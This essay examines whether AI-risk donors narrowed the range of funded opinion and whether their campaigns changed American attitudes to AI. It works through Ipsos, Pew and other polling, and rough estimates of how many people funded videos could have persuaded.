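Donors can change the range of opinions the public hears without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 200 people apply to a funder for money to study or write about AI. The funder gives no instructions but finds applicants more convincing when they share its concerns:

| Applicant's view of an AI catastrophe | Applicants | Success rate | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
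| Likely | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Unsure | 80 | 25% | 20 |
| Unlikely | 60 | 5% | 3 |

People who think catastrophe likely make up 30% of the applicants but 57% of the recipients, while the share who think it unlikely falls from 30% to 6%. A reporter who phones four recipients at random has about a 79% chance of reaching no sceptics, compared with about 24% if she phones four applicants. Everyone she speaks to could truthfully say that no donor had influenced their opinions.

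The numbers are made up, but real selection may be stronger because it repeats with each round of grants. Sceptics who expect a rejection stop applying and find other work. Recipients hire assistants, review applications and recommend people for the next round, and most of the people they know share their views. After several years, the funder may honestly believe that nearly every expert agrees with it.

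Hubinger's career shows how hard it can be to separate this effect from independent agreement. Before joining Anthropic, he worked at MIRI, which had received large grants from Open Philanthropy. He had direct knowledge of Anthropic when he confirmed Coxon's account, but he had also spent years in a field the donors helped to build. His estimate that the risk of extinction within a decade is above 10% therefore isn't fully independent of their choices.

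Donors also select projects by method. Crary (2026), a philosopher, objects that effective altruism treats giving as strategic investment, which rewards calculable effects and favours working within the existing system over transforming it. Her criticism covers the whole movement, but it suggests why a proposal to train 50 researchers might be more likely to win funding than one to put AI companies under public ownership. A funder can count the researchers, but nobody can calculate what a dollar contributes to public ownership. AI grantmakers have few reliable numbers even for the projects they prefer, so they rely heavily on their own judgement of what seems promising, which leaves more room for them to favour people who think as they do.

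Defenders can fairly reply that every funder chooses whose work to support. A cancer charity doesn't pay for research by people who think tumours are harmless, and nobody accuses it of controlling the debate. But the comparison works best for questions that evidence has largely settled. The probability of an AI catastrophe is still very uncertain, so a funder that might be wrong about it has a reason to pay people who could correct it.

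The other reply is that donors who fear AI aren't the only ones paying. AI companies and their investors employ far more people, and they have their own reasons to hire optimists. A lawmaker who listens to both groups hears a wider debate than either would provide alone. But some people would get little support from either group, such as a researcher who thinks AI products do serious harm but are less capable than the companies claim. Timnit Gebru's complaint about the research agenda is strongest in such cases.

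A funder could widen the range of views it supports by setting aside part of its budget for people who doubt its assumptions and letting an outsider choose them. It could also publish how many sceptics applied and how many received money, without naming anyone. Critics could then measure whether the funder favours people who agree with it, instead of inferring this from recipients' old jobs and forum accounts.

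## Disputed point: whether the campaigns changed public opinion

Sacks claims that donors' spending made Americans distrust AI. Evidence that sponsors were hidden or that grantees did what donors wanted can't establish this, because it doesn't show that the spending changed anyone's opinion. If he is right, distrust of AI should have grown in the United States as the spending grew, and by more than in countries the campaigns mostly didn't target. Americans should also fear roughly what the campaigns warned about. Surveys can check these predictions, but they can't show what Americans would have thought without the spending.

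### China, the United States and other rich countries

According to Roytburg, Sacks's evidence was that 83% of people in China see more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39% in the United States. The figures come from the polling company Ipsos, which interviewed 23,685 adults in 32 countries in April and May 2024. Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI "have more benefits than drawbacks", not whether a future AI could escape human control.

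Ipsos had asked the same question in November and December 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT and when Open Philanthropy was only starting to make grants for online video. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives 78% for China and 35% for the United States, a gap of 43 points. By 2024 the gap was 44 points, so nearly all of the difference that Sacks blames on propaganda existed before most of the public campaigning began.

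The table compares the two surveys for China and seven rich countries. Capstick (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, gives the later figures or the changes used to calculate them.

| Country | More benefits than drawbacks, late 2021 | Same question, spring 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 78% | 83% | +5 |
| Britain | 38% | 46% | +8 |
| Germany | 37% | 47% | +10 |
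| Australia | 37% | 44% | +7 |
| United States | 35% | 39% | +4 |
| Netherlands | 33% | 36% | +3 |
| Canada | 32% | 40% | +8 |
| France | 31% | 41% | +10 |

In 2021, the Dutch, Canadians and French all thought less of AI products than Americans did, although most of the campaigns described so far were in English and aimed at Americans or Britons. The comparison is imperfect, because Canadians watch American videos and PauseAI has a French chapter. But neither fact can explain why the French were the most sceptical of the 28 nationalities Ipsos surveyed that year, before PauseAI existed.

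Sacks could make a better argument from the last column. Opinion of AI products improved everywhere in the table, but by less in the United States than in most of the other rich countries. The six others gained 7.7 points on average, so the United States fell about 3.7 points short. If the campaigns caused the whole shortfall, they would account for

3.7 ÷ 44 ≈ 8%

of the gap with China. Even that is doubtful. Ipsos interviewed about 740 people per country on average, and a sample of that size has a margin of error of around 3.6 points either way. The Netherlands gained even less than the United States, and Britain, where effective altruism began, gained twice as much. Britain's gain since the first survey had shrunk to 5 points by spring 2025, while Germany's had reached 12, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Anyone who wants to see an effect of British campaigning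 can find one there, but a change that small could also be chance.

The gap between Chinese and American opinion of AI has more obvious causes than the campaigns. In 2021, 76% of Chinese respondents trusted companies that use AI as much as other companies, compared with 35% of Americans. Three-quarters of Chinese respondents expected AI to improve their freedom and legal rights, compared with 16% of Americans. Americans also have the least trust in their government to regulate AI responsibly of any country in Stanford HAI's comparison, at 31% against an average of 54%. People who think nobody will restrain a technology have a good reason to dislike it, regardless of what they have heard about extinction.

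China's figure is probably too high as well. Ipsos warns that its online samples in China and several other countries tend to be more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Across all countries in the 2021 survey, 59% of highly educated people saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 45% of the least educated.

Worry about AI is also common far beyond the countries where these donors campaign. In a survey of 25 countries on several continents, Pew Research Center found that more people were concerned than excited about the use of AI.

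### American concern since 2021

Pew has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the exact dates of each survey, so readers can compare the answers with the timing of events.

| Pew survey | More concerned than excited | Events since the previous survey |
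|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | Donors fund Kurzgesagt and Rational Animations; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | ChatGPT spreads; OpenAI releases GPT-4; FLI's open letter; the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | MIRI makes public communication a priority |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | Coefficient's spending on AI rises steeply |
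| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 80,000 Hours' videos; *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; FLI's television adverts; Humans First |

Concern about AI jumped 14 points in under eight months and has barely changed since. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but it used the same wording in December 2022 and August 2023, so the wording doesn't explain the jump.

ChatGPT had been available for about two weeks when Pew ran its December 2022 survey, and opinion was almost the same as a year earlier. Over the following months, millions of people tried the chatbot, or read about students cheating with it and companies replacing staff. They also heard the first famous warnings about extinction. FLI and the Center for AI Safety, which both had money from the donors in question, organised two of them. Sacks can therefore fairly say that donor-funded groups were active when opinion changed,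 but the survey can't be used to separate the effect of their warnings from the effect of ChatGPT's arrival.

Even if an open letter and a one-sentence statement changed public opinion, they were not a billion-dollar campaign. Both cost little to publish, and they made news mostly because of who signed them. The expensive public work came later, and the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both summer 2023 and summer 2026.

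This later work may have had an effect even though measured concern stayed flat. People often get used to a new technology, so concern might have fallen without the campaigns. Groups funded by the AI industry were also trying to move opinion the other way, and a poll records only the net result. Pew's question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified today would be counted the same way both times.

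The national figure also leaves out large changes within age groups. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern among adults under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Of the patterns in the surveys, this one best fits an effect of online video, because young adults watch a lot of it and their concern rose in the years when donors were paying creators to talk about AI.

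But young adults also have plenty of direct experience on which to base a low opinion of AI. Most use chatbots, and they are as likely to think the tools hurt their creativity as help it. They are looking for their first jobs, and the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 61% to 73% between 2024 and 2026. Among all adults it rose from 64% to 71%, and only 5% expect more jobs.

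Some campaigns, including FLI's adverts and one by PauseAI, played on people's fear of losing their jobs. National surveys can't separate the effect of FLI's adverts from that of everything else people heard about AI and work in spring 2026. But when the adverts started in February 2026, they ran in only five states, so pollsters could compare opinion there with opinion in similar states that didn't see them.

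The Pew and Ipsos polls found that Americans became much more worried about AI in daily life and, during the same years, somewhat more likely to see benefits in AI products. These findings are compatible, since a person might find a chatbot useful for writing letters and still worry about what such programs will do to her daughter's career. A campaign that had simply turned Americans against AI would probably have made both answers more negative.

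### Which dangers people have in mind

Research by the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026, supports Adelstein's point that most people fear something other than extinction. Existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. Seismic's staff work on AI safety, so they had no motive to make their own cause look unpopular.

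Five months later, 63% of Americans told *Politico*'s pollsters that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Several other polls in the weeks that followed produced similarly striking numbers:

| Poll | Published | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Politico* | Mid-September 2026 | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| CBS News | 18 September | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | A majority |
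| Quinnipiac University | 30 September | Concern about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
| AP-NORC | 8 October | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

These results are compatible with Seismic's, because people can be worried about a risk even if they rank it below others. Suppose 100 people score their worries out of ten, and each gives 9 to job losses, 8 to relationships and 7 to extinction. All 100 would rank extinction last, but they would probably say they were concerned about it if a pollster asked about extinction alone.

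The phrase "at least moderate" also sets a low bar. A person who thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will destroy humanity might reasonably call that a moderate risk, since few people would board an aircraft with those odds. The phrase groups that person with someone who thinks the chance is 40%, and with people who had never thought about the question before the poll. The 73% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concerns a potential threat to survival, which people can find easier to accept than a forecast of destruction.

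Extinction again looks less prominent when pollsters ask about several dangers. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said the university's results showed that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that concern about jobs crosses party lines. In Stanford HAI's comparison of the American public with AI experts, only 23% of the public expected AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs, against 73% of experts, and 21% expected it to help the economy, against 69%. Few of the donors' campaigns before 2026 were mainly about jobs or the economy.

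According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans would like to slow AI development but not stop it. This is closer to the position in the open letter from AI company employees than to the halt that the most radical groups, MIRI and PauseAI, demand. But people might reach this view without hearing from any campaign, so it is poor evidence that the moderate groups persuaded them.

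Nolan and Forlini cite the *Politico* poll as a sign that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism, but the dates don't support this. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the result on 16 September, the same day as the post that said the United States would never be an effective altruist country, so the pollsters must have done their interviews before most people could have seen the post. One poll also can't show growth without an earlier result for the same question.

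YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals concerned that AI could cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. Among conservatives, the share barely changed, going from 45% to 44%.

This split counts against the view that the campaigns explain the trend. Donors put substantial effort into reaching conservatives, through Humans First and the Alliance for Secure AI, and viewers of either party who watch a YouTube video get the same message. If the campaigns had been the main cause, conservatives should have become at least somewhat more worried. A simpler explanation is that President Trump and his officials embraced the AI industry, so liking or fearing AI became partly an expression of party loyalty. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)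 fits this explanation, since 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The campaigns may still have worried conservatives, while Republican leaders reassured them by about the same amount.

### What one resignation did

The fastest recorded change in public opinion followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Johnston cites data from Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, suggesting that AI's importance to the public rose more in a single week than over the previous year. That year included FLI's adverts, the sponsored videos and considerable publicity for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Coxon's posts apparently did more to raise public attention than those efforts had.

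However, people can think about AI more often without fearing it more or changing their minds about it, and some who read Coxon's posts concluded that he was exaggerating. The poll also can't separate his effect from that of Hubinger and the heads of AI companies, who soon added warnings of their own.

The campaigns may still have influenced how people reacted. A reader who had watched a video about *AI 2027* would have found Coxon's warning more familiar, and perhaps more believable. But Axios noted that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. Those grievances would have made people more willing to believe the worst of AI companies even if they had never seen a funded video.

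All the September and October polls in the table came after this week, while Pew's latest survey came before it. High numbers recorded during a panic may fall once news coverage shifts to other subjects, so it is too early to tell from these polls whether September changed American opinion permanently.

### Experiments, and a chatbot that grades itself

Experiments can show whether warnings change people's opinions, which trends alone can't. Researchers randomly assign people to see either a warning or something else. The two groups are otherwise alike on average, so any difference between their answers must come from the warning or from chance. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about it. Sacks is therefore right that such messages can influence the people who read them.

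It is a long way from there to a national trend. Participants in an experiment read what the researchers give them, while most people scroll past a video about AI or never see it. Survey experiments also usually record answers within minutes, when the effect is strongest. Suppose a video makes 4 in every 100 viewers more worried, and half of the remaining effect disappears each week. After four weeks it would be down to

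4 × 0.5⁴ = 0.25

in every 100. These numbers are invented, and a frightening film may stay with people longer than a headline does. But a campaign that wants to change votes or laws needs an effect that lasts for months, so the first few minutes matter least. Repetition could keep an effect alive.

Campaigners often rely on much weaker evidence. *Preventing AI from killing everyone* is a donation appeal from AIGSI × AISGF, which built a chatbot to persuade people that AI might kill everyone. The appeal reports that users moved, on average, nearly halfway towards "Completely changed my mind" on a scale from 0 to 10. The group concludes that its approach is working and calls it "literally the most effective way to spend money right now".

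The rating has several problems. The question was "How helpful was this?", but the top of the scale meant a complete change of mind. A user who found the conversation fairly helpful without changing her mind might well have chosen 5. One user gave a 0 because he already agreed with the chatbot. The group doesn't seem to have asked users for their views before the conversation, and it mentions no comparison group that talked to a chatbot about something else.

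The people who gave ratings were also unlikely to be typical. They had clicked on an advert or found the chatbot some other way, and had stayed long enough to answer. Suppose that out of every 100 people who open the chatbot, 10 rate it at 5 on average and the other 90 leave unmoved. The average among everyone who opened it would be

(10 × 5 + 90 × 0) ÷ 100 = 0.5

on the ten-point scale, a tenth of the advertised result. The group does separate users who came from untargeted adverts and calls them more representative, which helps a little. But they still chose to click.

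The group's other numbers measure interest. About 5% of people who saw its long Reddit adverts clicked on them, compared with a usual rate of 0.2% to 0.6%, and each click cost between $0.10 and $0.50. At those prices, $1 million would buy between 2 million and 10 million clicks, if the group could keep finding new people to interest. The group infers from readers' comments that it is convincing people, but readers who comment are even fewer and less typical than those who click.

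The group could easily test the chatbot properly by asking everyone for their opinion first, randomly assigning half of them to a conversation about an unrelated subject, and asking everyone again a month later. Until someone does this, critics have no more reason than donors to believe the chatbot changes minds on a large scale.

### How far two popular videos could move the country

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. ControlAI paid for two of the most successful sponsored videos on record, which together had 3.4 million views. Assume that every view came from a different American adult, out of about 260 million, and that one viewer in ten changed their mind about AI. The number persuaded would be

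3.4 million × 0.1 = 340,000

and national opinion would move by

340,000 ÷ 260 million ≈ 0.13 percentage points.

This is meant as an upper limit for those two videos. Some people watched twice, and many viewers were children or lived outside the United States. A success rate of one in ten would also be extraordinarily high for a single video. Some viewers probably already agreed with the message, and others may have become more sceptical.

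The first two films on 80,000 Hours' channel had a combined 11.6 million views, bringing the total for all four videos to 15 million. On the same generous assumptions, those views would move opinion by about 0.58 points. A 14-point rise, like the one Pew found in 2023, would require 36.4 million adults to change their minds. At one changed mind per ten viewings, that would take at least 364 million viewings, or 1.4 for every adult in the country.

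Besides these four videos, donors have paid for other publicity, including FLI's television adverts and 80,000 Hours' social media adverts. Short adverts usually persuade a far smaller share of viewers than long videos do. A fuller estimate would need the number of American adults each campaign reached, how often it reached them, and the share of them it persuaded, as measured in a controlled experiment.

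Pew's latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, about 14 times the 0.13 points that the two sponsored videos could have achieved at most, so the flat trend since 2023 can't show that the videos failed. An effect too small for any national poll to detect might still be worth paying for. If even one in a hundred of those 340,000 people wrote to Congress, lawmakers would receive 3,400 letters. But a campaign that depends on effects of this size can't be the reason half of all Americans are worried about AI.

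### Influence through journalists and lawmakers

Counting viewers leaves out people who never see a funded video but hear its message from someone else. A reporter on a Tarbell fellowship may write an article that millions read, and television producers may then take up the subject. In a typical case described by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Jeffrey Ladish, founder of the research group Palisade, decided that his field had enough research and too few people to explain it. He later appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc*, which has 5.8 million views on YouTube. A senator's followers may trust him on AI far more than they would trust an unfamiliar charity.

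Sanders has since proposed a ban on superintelligence. Influencing voters through politicians could be the most powerful route open to donors, because voters often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they already support. It could also explain part of the growth in concern among liberals that YouGov found. But Sanders has criticised technology companies for years and had his own reasons to take up the subject. Anyone who credits or blames a donor for what Sanders's supporters think would have to show both that funded people changed Sanders's view and that he then changed his supporters' views.

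Local American officials, who had little contact with the donors, also quickly became more supportive of regulating AI. Capstick describes a study by researchers at four universities, who asked about 1,000 township, municipal and county policymakers in 2022 and 2023 whether the government should regulate AI. Agreement rose from 55.7% to 73.7%, with increases in both parties. These officials worked in local government, away from the congressional offices where Open Philanthropy paid for fellows. The public's concern rose by 14 points over roughly the same period, which suggests that both groups were responding to something everyone could see, such as ChatGPT and the news about it. The warnings of spring 2023 were part of that news, so the donors' influence can't be ruled out.
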